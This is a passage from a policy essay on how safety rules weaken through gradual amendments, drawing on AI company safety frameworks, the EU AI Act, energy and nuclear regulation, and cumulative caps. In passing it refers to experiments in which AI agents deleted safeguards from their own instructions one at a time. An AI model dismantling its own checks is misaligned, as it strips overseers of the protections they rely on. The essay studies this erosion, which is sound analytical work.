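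In February, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, but it paused anyway in November. The pledge had never led to such a pause while it was in force. Anyone predicting the company's behaviour from the text alone would have expected the opposite. The company also did more than its text required. On 9 November, it said it had deliberately held back some of its new models' skills at AI research, such as improving the design of language models.

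However, the text may have had some influence on the pause. Version 3.0 kept one firm promise about misuse, to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and the classifiers among those protections were the reason for the pause. Public pressure and the coming share sale may have mattered too. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how METR's findings appeared just as Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. One pause is not enough evidence to tell which of these causes was decisive.

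Outsiders also can't rely on a voluntary pause as much as on a rule, because Anthropic can end the pause whenever it is satisfied, without anyone else's agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation instead. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week delay is costly in this industry, but it is debatable whether it counts as extended.

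### Clauses that depend on competitors

According to GovAI's comparison, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and the company will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the strong safeguards no longer stay in place by default when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these clauses apply.

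Such clauses connect the policies of different companies. If two companies may each relax their safeguards to match the other's, a small relaxation by one permits a small relaxation by the other, and so on, even though neither would have made the whole change alone. A clause can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic now commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works clearly better and costs no more.

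In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make a relaxation visible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

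The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks under the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out another change missing from the company's own list. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that it had trained for misuse, but the new framework required this only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. As with Anthropic's wider exception in 2024, readers had to compare the two texts to find the relaxation.

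Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was openly conditional a year before Anthropic's policy was. In the February 2025 version, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. In September 2025, within six months of OpenAI's decision to stop tracking a similar risk, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

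xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. The final version contained numerical limits, which make later relaxations easy to spot. One allowed a model to lie in up to half the cases in a standard honesty test. A policy with a limit this loose could stay unchanged for years and still be weak.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study that scores these policies over time, cautions that adaptation and weakening look alike when a company publishes no change log. Anthropic's and OpenAI's omissions suggest that a company's own log is not enough either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly tracks edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Such a tracker can show that a text changed and when, but readers still have to judge why.

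Scorecards are less useful for this purpose. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, one edition of which appeared in July 2026. These grades mainly compare companies with one another and with the graders' standards, and a company could keep its grade while dropping an old promise and adding a new report. The institute is also a party to the debate. It called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), has criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Its grades may still be right, but the evidence for each one is worth checking.

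### The EU AI Act

A company can amend its own safety policy quickly, but only the EU's legislators can change the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules set to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, applied from February 2025. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. The most extensive rules cover high-risk systems, for example those that select job applicants or assess people for loans. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover.

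In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The technical standards were behind schedule, and the Commission argued that companies could not comply without them. It wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, and at the latest in December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for products. Under the proposal, companies would also no longer have to make sure that their staff understood AI, or register systems that they had themselves judged exempt from the high-risk rules.

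Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. They accepted the two later dates but made them fixed, so late standards could not delay the rules further. They kept the duty to register exempted systems and added a ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. The agreement delays most high-risk rules by 16 months and the rules for products by a year. It does not change the dates for the original bans or the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied.

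This procedure comes closer to a baseline test than a company's changelog does. Legislators had the 2024 text in front of them, debated the total delay, and rejected some of the proposed relaxations. Outsiders can also check the reason for the delay, which is that the standards are not ready. But if legislators postpone the rules again, they will probably measure the new delay from December 2027 rather than August 2026.

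A delay can also have a permanent effect. The Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start only if its maker later changes the design significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A company that begins selling recruitment software in 2027, before the delayed rules start, could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting them. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first day of sale.

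## Laws that forbid falling below an earlier standard

The EU's legislators can postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules again whenever they have the votes. Laws in some other fields contain a *non-regression clause*, which forbids weakening a standard below a stated earlier level. American lawyers usually call this an "anti-backsliding" provision. It makes a baseline test compulsory, and a court can cancel an amendment that fails the test.

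How much such a clause prevents depends on its wording. One that rules out a single reason for relaxing a rule does little to stop a government that has another reason. For example, an EU agreement on fixed-term work bars governments from using the agreement itself as grounds for reducing workers' protection. Germany had let employers offer fixed-term contracts without restriction to people over 60, then lowered the age to 58 and later to 52. In *Mangold* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice found that lowering the age did not breach the clause, because Germany did so to get more older people into work. The Court still rejected the German rule as age discrimination.

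### A ratchet for household appliances

The United States has a stricter clause for the energy efficiency of appliances. In 1983 the Department of Energy decided that none of nine kinds of appliance needed a minimum standard, and a court rejected most of that decision two years later. In 1987 Congress wrote the first standards into law and barred the Secretary of Energy from prescribing "any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a product or "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency". The department must review each standard about every six years, but can only tighten it or leave it unchanged.

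Each tightening therefore raises the baseline, like a ratchet. A step test is enough here because the clause forbids any loss, however small.

Changing how efficiency is measured could weaken a standard even if its number stays the same, so the law requires the department to adjust the number when the method changes. A similar problem arose after 1997, when the Environmental Protection Agency replaced a one-hour limit on ozone pollution with an eight-hour limit. The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, held that the agency's rules for the change had arbitrarily removed a safeguard and violated the Clean Air Act's anti-backsliding provision.

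The main test of the appliance clause was the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), which concerned the efficiency of air conditioners. The law measures this by a seasonal ratio of cooling to electricity called SEER. Congress had set the minimum SEER for most central air conditioners at 10. On 22 January 2001 the department published a final rule raising the minimum to 13 for units made from 2006. Within two weeks, under a new president, it delayed the rule's formal effective date, and in April it suspended that date indefinitely. In May 2002 it withdrew the rule and set the minimum at 12.

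A minimum of 12 is stricter than 10 but weaker than 13, since it lets an air conditioner use about 8% more electricity than a minimum of 13 would for the same cooling. The department argued that a new standard became the baseline only after it had taken effect and the department had finished any reconsideration of it. The judges replied that the department could then avoid the clause forever by suspending each standard or reconsidering it repeatedly. They held that a standard becomes the baseline when it is published, even though manufacturers have years to comply. According to the Energy Information Administration's *13 SEER Standard for Central Air Conditioners and Heat Pumps*, the ruling restored the minimum of 13 from January 2006.

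The clause had this effect because people outside the department could enforce it. Anyone who will be harmed by an efficiency rule has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. In this case the challengers included environmental and consumer groups and ten states.

### Attempts to loosen the clause since 2025

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced 24 actions to weaken or remove efficiency standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) reports that two had become final by late August 2026, removing the standards for their categories. The rest were 21 proposed rules and one request for information.

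The department has offered several readings of the clause that would permit these changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) describes three of them:

- The clause protects only the levels that Congress wrote into the law, so the department may undo its own tightenings.
- It does not apply to kinds of product that the department itself added to the programme. In a proposal on battery chargers, the Department of Energy (2025) asked the public whether this was so.
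- It does not apply to some limits on water use.

The first reading would replace the ratchet with a fixed floor from decades ago. Under that reading, the department could have lowered the air-conditioner standard from 13 to 12 in 2002, because 12 was still above Congress's 10. This conflicts with the Second Circuit's decision, which other appeals courts need not follow. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) also argues from the clause's wording that the rollbacks are illegal. The argument about water has more support, since another appeals court has doubted that the department may regulate the water use of dishwashers and washing machines at all.

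Congress can weaken a standard when the department can't, because a clause in an ordinary law can make an agency ask the legislature for permission but can't bind the legislature itself. In 2025 Congress cancelled three rules that had recently tightened standards for certain gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Secretary revoke a standard after a petition and a four-part test, and the bill then went to a Senate committee.

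### A clause with exceptions

Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, also from 1987, covers the permits that limit what factories and sewage works may discharge. A renewed permit generally may not set a weaker limit than the previous one, but Congress listed five exceptions.

| A weaker limit is possible if | A comparable reason for raising the invoice company's cap |
|---|---|
| The plant has changed substantially since the last permit | The company has bought a business with larger invoices |
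| New information would have justified a weaker limit at the time, or the permit writer made a technical or legal mistake | Old records show that the board overestimated the number of forged invoices |
| Events outside the operator's control make it necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists | The company's bank no longer accepts transfers below $1,500 |
| The operator has obtained a variance under certain other sections of the Act | The board has approved a higher cap under a separate emergency procedure |
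| The operator installed the required equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit | The company hired the required checkers, but they can't keep up |

These exceptions depend on the reason for a relaxation, whatever its size. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so an agency can't justify a relaxation by rewriting its own guidance. The last exception allows a rule to be relaxed to match practice, as Anthropic's was when it extended its test interval, but only after the operator has properly tried to comply. The new limit must also reflect the control that the operator achieved.

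Because each permit is compared with the previous one, a plant could use one exception at one renewal and another at the next, and its limit could end up far from the original. Congress therefore added two floors that none of the exceptions can override. A weaker limit must still meet the national guidelines in force at the time, and it must not cause the river or lake to violate its water quality standard. (Some other laws allow a fixed total of deterioration from a baseline.)

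### Harm to something already damaged

A non-regression clause does little good if the level it protects is already bad. If staff at the invoice company now check only 60% of payments, a rule against checking fewer would preserve a level that the auditor, the finance director and the insurer would all have rejected at the start.

American courts faced this problem with salmon in the Columbia and Snake rivers, where federal dams kill many of the migrating fish. In 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service reviewed whether a plan for operating the dams would jeopardize the fish, which the Endangered Species Act forbids. It treated the dams and the operations it considered compulsory as part of the existing environment, then asked whether the plan would be appreciably worse for the fish than a hypothetical way of running the same dams.

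In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected this method, reasoning that it would let agencies destroy a species gradually, in a "slow slide into oblivion", if each step was modest enough. Suppose a river has 10,000 salmon and the Service regards a 3% loss as too small to matter. If each new project kills 3% of the remaining fish, about 4,800 will remain after 24 projects.

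The court required the Service to consider the plan's effects together with the harm the fish had already suffered, and to assess whether the species could still survive and recover. It did not order the agencies to reverse all past damage, because an action jeopardizes a species only if it makes the situation worse. But the Service can approve less additional harm when the situation is already worse.

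This test doesn't require anyone to choose a baseline year, a choice that is often disputed. Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, points out that ecosystems keep changing and have no natural equilibrium to use as a reference. If regulators choose an earlier date, the present looks more degraded. Science can inform the choice, but people still have to decide what they want to protect. Under the court's test, they have to decide how much risk of extinction to accept. Judges rejected later plans for the same dams in 2011 and 2016, so the 2008 ruling did not settle how to run them.

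### Judicial independence in the European Union

Countries must respect certain values, including the rule of law, to join the European Union. In *Repubblika* (2021), the Court of Justice held that they may not reduce their protection of those values after joining. Repubblika, a Maltese campaign group, had challenged the appointment of several judges, arguing that the prime minister had too much control over who was chosen. A Maltese court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed Malta's system for appointing judges.

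The Court compared Malta's rules with those in force when the country joined in 2004. Malta had since created a committee to assess candidates, and a prime minister who wanted to appoint someone the committee had not recommended had to give reasons. The Court saw this as an improvement on 2004 and found no breach.

Using the level at accession as the floor is convenient, because the other members examined and accepted each country's institutions at that time. A country that joined with weaker courts would have a lower floor, but EU law separately requires every member's courts to meet a minimum standard of independence. It is less clear whether a country that improves its courts after joining may later undo the improvement. The Court's general wording forbids any reduction, which suggests that it may not, but in Malta's case the Court made its comparison with the level at accession.

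A government can also weaken its courts through many changes that each look defensible. Hungary lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, challenged this as age discrimination and won in 2012. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and few of the judges returned to their old positions. The judgment addressed only the age discrimination, not the effect on the courts as a whole.

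Kim Lane Scheppele, Dimitry Kochenov and Barbara Grabowska-Moroz proposed a "systemic infringement action" in *EU Values Are Law, after All* (2020). The Commission would collect a government's related breaches into one case and argue that together they violate the EU's basic values. The Court could then order the government to repair the whole system rather than one law. Scheppele had earlier used the word "Frankenstate" for a state that combines rules borrowed from various democracies into something undemocratic. A government can defend each rule by naming a respectable country that has it, so a court needs to examine the combination.

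The Court had already accepted part of this reasoning. In *A.K.* (2019), a case about Poland, it held that features of a system for choosing judges might each be acceptable alone but together cast doubt on the judges' independence. In 2022 the Commission sued Hungary over a law restricting what minors may see about homosexuality and gender change, and asked the Court to find a separate breach of the EU's basic values. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court, recommended in June 2025 that it do so. Her opinion supports the proposal's legal basis, but it concerned a single law, so it doesn't establish how judges should add up many small breaches.

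Aggregation also creates uncertainty for governments that act in good faith. A minister who changes a court's budget can check whether the change is lawful today, but can't easily predict whether a future court will count it as part of a pattern. Judges could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the Commission to show how the changes reinforce one another, as the harmful pairs of agent edits did, not just that there are many of them.

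### Objections to a fixed baseline

The baseline may have been a mistake, because the Department of Energy has to predict 30 years of prices and buying habits when it sets a standard. In 2016 it estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over that period, but by 2021 its estimate was 0.25, about a third less. If a published standard turns out to cost more than it saves, the clause keeps it in force until Congress acts. Opponents can go to court, and in August 2026 judges ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 rule for ovens and cooktops (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*). But opponents have to file within 60 days of a rule's publication, long before anyone has experience of how it works.

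A floor may also discourage people from adopting an ambitious rule. Suppose the invoice company considers requiring a second person to approve every payment. The requirement has a 40% chance of saving $50,000 a year and a 60% chance of costing $40,000 a year, and the company will know which after one year. If it can then drop the requirement, the expected gain over ten years is 0.4 × $500,000 − 0.6 × $40,000 = $176,000. If it can't, the expected result is 0.4 × $500,000 − 0.6 × $400,000, a loss of $40,000. A sensible board would therefore try the rule only if it could drop it later. This effect is hard to observe because nobody keeps a record of the rules that regulators decided not to propose. It is not always decisive, since the department adopted the SEER 13 standard with the clause in force.

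Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) defends small changes more generally. Lindblom, a political scientist, argued that officials can't list every goal and predict every consequence of a complex policy, and often disagree about the goals. He thought they do better by comparing a few options that differ slightly from current policy, because they know roughly what that policy does and need to predict only the effect of the difference. They can then observe the result and correct an error before it becomes serious. On this view, the first version of a rule has no special authority, since the people who wrote it knew the least about how it would work.

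Lindblom's argument is a strong one against trying to perfect a safety rule before adopting it, but a weaker one against ever looking back at earlier versions. Officials can learn from a small step only if its effects show up soon and they can still reverse it. In the agent experiments, deleting safeguards had no visible effect until another safeguard failed. Lindblom also conceded that his method does not by itself protect every important value. He relied on other agencies and interest groups to defend whatever one office neglected, so his argument applies less well where a single company writes, amends and interprets its own rule.

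### Ways to keep a baseline from becoming a trap

Exceptions for new evidence answer much of the first two objections. If the invoice company's board may drop the second approval once records show that it costs more than it saves, the trial is worth $176,000 again. The exception has to specify who judges the evidence. The Clean Water Act's exceptions are useful partly because outsiders can challenge a permit that relies on them.

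An expiry date forces a review even if nobody proposes an amendment. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* added dates on which certain regulations would lapse unless the department extended them. The department later withdrew that version, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* reports that a matching proposal remained pending. But a busy or reluctant agency can end a protection with an expiry date by doing nothing. An organisation can avoid this by putting the expiry date on the relaxation instead of on the rule. If a manager raises the company's cap to $1,100 for six months, the cap then returns to $1,000 unless somebody makes the case for the higher figure again.

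A third possibility is to make a rule harder to loosen than to tighten. At the company, any manager could lower the cap, but raising it would require new evidence and a board vote. Unlike requiring a two-thirds majority for every amendment, this would not let a minority block the tighter limits that a faster agent makes necessary.

By contrast, the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), proposed in July, would require the department to follow its procedures for consultation and analysis when it tightens an appliance standard but let it skip many of them when it loosens one. The department argues that a stricter standard forces manufacturers to redesign products on the basis of uncertain forecasts, while a looser one forces no changes and can be assessed using experience with the existing rule.

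Donohoo-Vallett, Hogan and Shah, three former department officials, reply in *DOE’s Proposed Process Rule Revisions* that loosening standards can also be costly, because competitors with cheaper, less efficient products could undercut manufacturers that have already paid to comply, and buyers could face higher energy bills. Walton (2026) reports in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that manufacturers broadly support the proposal but do not want it to "apply retroactively to standards already finalized".

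The department is right that experience makes a relaxation easier to assess, so it should have to publish that evidence rather than skip the analysis. This is little burden if the evidence exists. The harder procedure should apply to changes in the direction where a mistake would be worse. An appliance standard that is too strict or too loose mostly costs money. A safety rule that is too loose may cause permanent harm, whereas people can usually recover from a few years of unnecessary precautions.

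The proposal would also rule out small improvements. A tighter standard would normally have to save at least 10% of a product's energy use, or two quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, about 2% of the energy the United States uses in a year. The Congressional Research Service tested a lower threshold, 0.3 quadrillion, on the 26 standards the department issued from 2013 to 2017. That threshold would have blocked 14 of them, which together accounted for 8% of the energy saved.

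A procedure that makes it harder to relax a rule than to tighten it works only if somebody other than the proposer decides which amendments are relaxations. Otherwise, a manager who wants to exempt existing suppliers from the cap could call the change a clarification and avoid the board's vote. An amendment that does both, such as raising the cap and adding a logging requirement, is even harder to classify. The board could require the manager to split it in two, so that the logging requirement takes effect at once and the higher cap has to be justified separately.

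## Running totals and caps on cumulative relaxation

A strict non-regression clause forbids every loss, including losses worth accepting, whereas a *cumulative cap* allows some loss but limits the total relaxation since the baseline, however many amendments produced it. To enforce a cap, an organisation measures each relaxation in a common unit and records it in a ledger. When the total would exceed the cap, the organisation either stops relaxing the rule or refers the decision to someone more senior.

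Suppose the invoice company estimates how much each amendment adds to its expected yearly loss from wrong payments, and sets a cap of $20,000 above the loss expected under the original rule.

| Amendment | Change in expected yearly loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Finance raises the payment cap to $1,100 | +$3,000 | $3,000 |
| Procurement exempts existing suppliers from checks | +$9,000 | $12,000 |
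| The agent must log every transfer | −$2,000 | $10,000 |
| IT reviews the log monthly instead of daily | +$7,000 | $17,000 |
| Finance proposes a payment cap of $1,210 | +$4,000 | $21,000 |

The last amendment is one of the smaller ones, but it would take the total past $20,000, so it goes to the board with the whole list attached. The board can still approve it, or raise the cumulative cap if it thinks the savings justify the losses.

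A ledger is useful when departments amend different parts of a rule. If the company only changed one number, it wouldn't need a ledger, because anyone could subtract the original figure from the current one. The ledger works only if the estimates of each amendment's effect are sound and it makes sense to add them.

### Core damage at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants already produce estimates of this kind. Their engineers model the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and calculate how often each would occur. One result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel. A plant can cite these figures when it asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a change to its licensed design or operation. The limits appear in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed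 Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174.

| Increase in core damage frequency per year | What the NRC does with the application |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million ("very small") | Considers it, usually without requiring the plant's total frequency |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

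The guide has a second set of limits, ten times lower, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety. A change must meet both sets.

Suppose a plant makes ten changes that each raise its core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million per year. Each increase is "very small", but together they add 9 in a million. If the plant had requested that increase in one application, it would have had to show that its total core damage frequency was below 100 in a million per year. Twelve such changes would add 10.8 in a million, more than the NRC would normally consider in one application.

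The NRC therefore asks plants to track cumulative effects. An application should list every earlier change that the plant submitted for approval but has not yet built into its risk model, with the calculated increase in risk. Once a change is in the model, it drops off the list and becomes part of the baseline for the next application. The NRC also wants to see the cumulative impact of past changes when a plant's figures are close to the limits.

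However, the guide sets no cap on the total increase in risk since a plant opened. The main check is the overall level of 100 in a million, so plants that start with lower risk have more room to increase it. A plant that starts at 20 in a million, for example, could make 88 changes that each add 0.9 in a million before reaching that level.

An earlier draft of the guide put more emphasis on the cumulative effect of risk increases. NRC (1997) quotes a principle that "proposed increases in risk and their cumulative effect, are small". In the 2018 version, the principle mentions only the increases, and the request to track their cumulative effect comes later in the guide.

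### When the entries do not add up

Adding separate estimates can understate the combined risk. Suppose a plant needs emergency cooling once in 100 years, and either of two pumps can provide it. Each pump fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, so core damage occurs once in a million years (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year). The plant then proposes to test the pumps less often, which would raise each one's failure rate to 1.9%.

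| Pumps tested less often | Core damage per million years | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | – |
| Only the first | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the second | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 3.61 | 2.61 |

The separate increases sum to 1.80, but the combined increase is 2.61 because each pump is the other's backup. The masked deletions in the AI agents' instructions were an extreme case, since each did almost no measurable harm until the last safeguard was gone.

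The NRC prefers plants to use a model that already includes their earlier changes. The second change then adds 3.61 − 1.90 = 1.71, which is no longer "very small". Entries measured this way always sum to the total change in the model, because each one starts where the previous one ended. But whoever asks second faces a stricter review for an identical change.

No model includes failures that nobody has thought of. Partly for this reason, the NRC also expects plants to preserve "defence in depth", meaning several successive layers of protection, even when the calculated risk is low. It restricts how plants can use safety improvements to offset relaxations. A plant may combine the two in one application and ask the NRC to judge the net effect, but it should not make a fairly likely accident more frequent and claim credit for better protection against a rare one, such as an earthquake.

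### Changes that plants make without asking

Plants make many changes under a different rule, section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which lets them proceed without approval if a change meets eight criteria. Two of these forbid "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. Before 1999, a plant needed approval if a change might increase either at all. This was a burden when the increase was trivial, but it kept small increases from accumulating without the NRC's approval. The 1999 amendment allowed minimal increases, so a series of them could add up to a large one without approval, just as amounts of sugar too small to taste add up in Luce's coffee example.

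Section 50.59 is a step test because plants compare each change with their current safety report, including any changes made since its last update. Plants must send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every two years, so the NRC could add up the effects, but the rule sets no limit on the total. Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not apply to these changes either, although the plant's risk model should include them the next time the plant seeks approval for something else.

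The NRC is now rewriting section 50.59. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and in July 2026 it published a proposed rule of more than 550 pages. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC estimated that the whole package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion.

Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a plant could use its calculated core damage frequency to show that an increase is no more than minimal. It would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins, and use a risk model the NRC had accepted for an earlier application. The NRC argues that such models can reveal risks that traditional analysis misses and would make decisions more consistent.

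The NRC's explanation of this option does not mention a running total. If "minimal" came to mean "very small" in the sense of the 2018 guide, a plant could make all ten changes of 9 in 10 million on its own authority. The proposal would, however, produce the numbers that a running total needs. Calculated increases can be added up, unlike engineers' judgements that a change is "minimal", so the NRC could require a ledger with little extra work.

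Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC's public meeting slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported in late October that the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC completed under the order was a separate rule, which covers the use of test data from government reactor projects.

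### A fixed allowance of air pollution

American air-quality law has a true cumulative cap. In 1977 Congress worried that places with clean air would gradually become as polluted as the national standards allowed. In each such area, the law therefore lets a pollutant's concentration rise by only a fixed amount, called an increment, above its level at a baseline date. The size of the increment depends on the class of area. In 2010 the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, added increments for fine particles.

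| Class of area | Permitted rise in nitrogen dioxide (annual average, µg/m³) | Permitted rise in fine particles (annual average, µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| I: large national parks and wilderness areas | 2.5 | 1 |
| II: most other areas with clean air | 25 | 4 |
| III: areas where a state chooses to allow more industry | 50 | 8 |

Suppose a Class II area has 30 µg/m³ of nitrogen dioxide at the baseline date. Its ceiling is 55, although the national standard is 100. If the first new factory adds 15, the second can add at most 10. If it adds all 10, a third must emit almost nothing or find another polluter willing to cut its emissions. In an area that starts at 90, the national standard limits the total rise to 10.

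Companies generally use up the increment in the order in which they apply. This is simple, but an early factory of little value can use up the share that a more useful one needs later. The invoice company's ledger has the same weakness, because the manager who asks first gets the easiest approval. The board could reserve part of the cap for later in the year, as a state can reserve part of an increment.

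The increments are fixed, but the baseline is less certain. Pollution from large factories counts against the increment from a date set in the regulations, but pollution from smaller sources counts only once somebody first applies for a major permit in the area. Any pollution that small sources add before then becomes part of the baseline. The law professor Stensvaag (2005) examined the "random, chaotic" process that produces these dates. Stensvaag also pointed out that an area's boundaries strongly affect when counting begins, yet the Clean Air Act provides little guidance on where to draw them.

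### Why a limit on each step is not a cap

Ethereum, a public blockchain, shows how little a limit on the size of each step can restrict the total change. Transactions are grouped into blocks, and a "gas limit" caps the computing work in each block. If the limit is too high, ordinary computers can't check the blocks fast enough, and control of the network passes to people with expensive machines. The computer that proposes a block can raise or lower the limit by at most 1/1024 of its previous value, just under 0.1%.

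If every block proposer raises Ethereum's gas limit by the maximum of 1/1024, the limit doubles after about 710 blocks. At one block every 12 seconds, that takes about 2 hours 22 minutes. In a day the limit could rise more than a thousandfold. A cumulative cap of 10% above the starting value would stop the rise after 97 blocks, or about 19 minutes.

In practice, Ethereum's operators took from February to November 2025 to raise the limit from 30 million to 60 million units, because they debated and tested each increase. The number of people who had to agree restrained the increases, while the cap on step size only prevents any single proposer from changing the limit abruptly.

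Some limits on the size of each change also cap the total. Industry guidance on section 50.59, which the NRC has endorsed, treats an increase in the radiation dose people would receive in an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. After *n* such increases, at least 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains, so the calculated dose can approach the limit but not pass it.

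The invoice company could do the same, though its board would have to choose a ceiling for the payment cap. If the board chose $2,000 and let managers raise the cap each month by up to 10% of the remaining gap, the cap would be about $1,920 after 24 amendments rather than $9,850.

### Privacy losses that provably add up

In most fields, people assume that losses add up. Differential privacy is unusual because there is a theorem. It is a method of publishing statistics about confidential data, such as medical records, by adding random noise to each answer. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ only in one person's data. A procedure *M* has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

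Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is 0.1, including one person's data can make any answer at most e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely, so someone who sees the answer learns little about that person.

Suppose someone asks two questions, with losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂. One person's data can change the probability of the first answer by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and of the second by at most e^ε₂. The probability of getting both answers can therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This result, the basic composition theorem, holds even if the person asking chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

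The database owner can therefore set a total budget of, say, ε = 1, and refuse to answer any question that would push the sum above it. Ten questions at 0.1 each use it up. The sum is an upper limit on the loss, and is often higher than necessary. For 1,000 questions at 0.01 each, basic composition gives a limit of 10, but a more advanced theorem lowers it to about 1.8 if the owner accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

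In a safety ledger, too, the combined loss must never exceed the sum of the entries. With the two pumps, it does exceed the sum when engineers assess each change separately, and in most organisations nobody has checked whether the requirement is met.

Even with a theorem, someone must decide how large the budget should be. For the 2020 census redistricting data, the US Census Bureau chose a total ε of about 19.6. Since e^19.6 is over 300 million, the formal guarantee is very weak, although a realistic attacker might learn far less than it allows. Critics still complained that the noise made the data less accurate.

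### Changes that do not fit on one scale

The invoice company's ledger is in dollars, so it has no obvious place for a leak of suppliers' bank details or for an employee wrongly suspected because of the agent's mistake. The company could put a price on each, but a manager could then use savings on duplicate payments to justify more leaks. Keeping a separate ledger for each kind of harm avoids this. Air regulators keep one for each pollutant, and the NRC's two measures of accident risk each have their own limits. But separate ledgers take more work, and people may choose to relax rules against harms that have no ledger.

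Other changes never reach a ledger because nobody proposes them, so someone has to look for them. Pipes corrode, experienced staff leave, temporary repairs stay in place for years, policies drift, and staff stop reading the requests they approve.

Many countries require a review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. Reviewers consider ageing, modifications and operating experience together, and compare the plant with current standards as well as its original design. They can find that a plant falls short of current standards even if it has not deteriorated. The United States relies instead on continuous inspection and on reviews when a plant renews its licence. However, American chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances must update their hazard analysis at least every five years.

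Engineers in the offshore oil and gas industry also hold "creeping change" hazard studies, especially for ageing platforms. A team uses a list of prompts about equipment, operations and staffing to identify what has gradually changed since the design, then considers whether several of these changes could defeat the same safeguard. The study produces a list of concerns rather than a total, so it requires no common unit. But a team that works on the platform every day may regard the platform's present condition as normal, so it needs outsiders and the original design documents.

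Once a year, a small group at the invoice company could ask what would have to go wrong for a forged $5,000 invoice to get through, and compare the answer with that from the year the company adopted the rule. This could reveal a shrinking safety margin that may not show up in a ledger of expected losses.

Reviews of this kind happen years apart, so harm can occur between them. The NRC warns that changes affecting a large class of equipment could together cause unexpected failures. When the effects are uncertain, it prefers that plants introduce such changes slowly and monitor the equipment.

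### Resetting the ledger, splitting entries and spending the allowance

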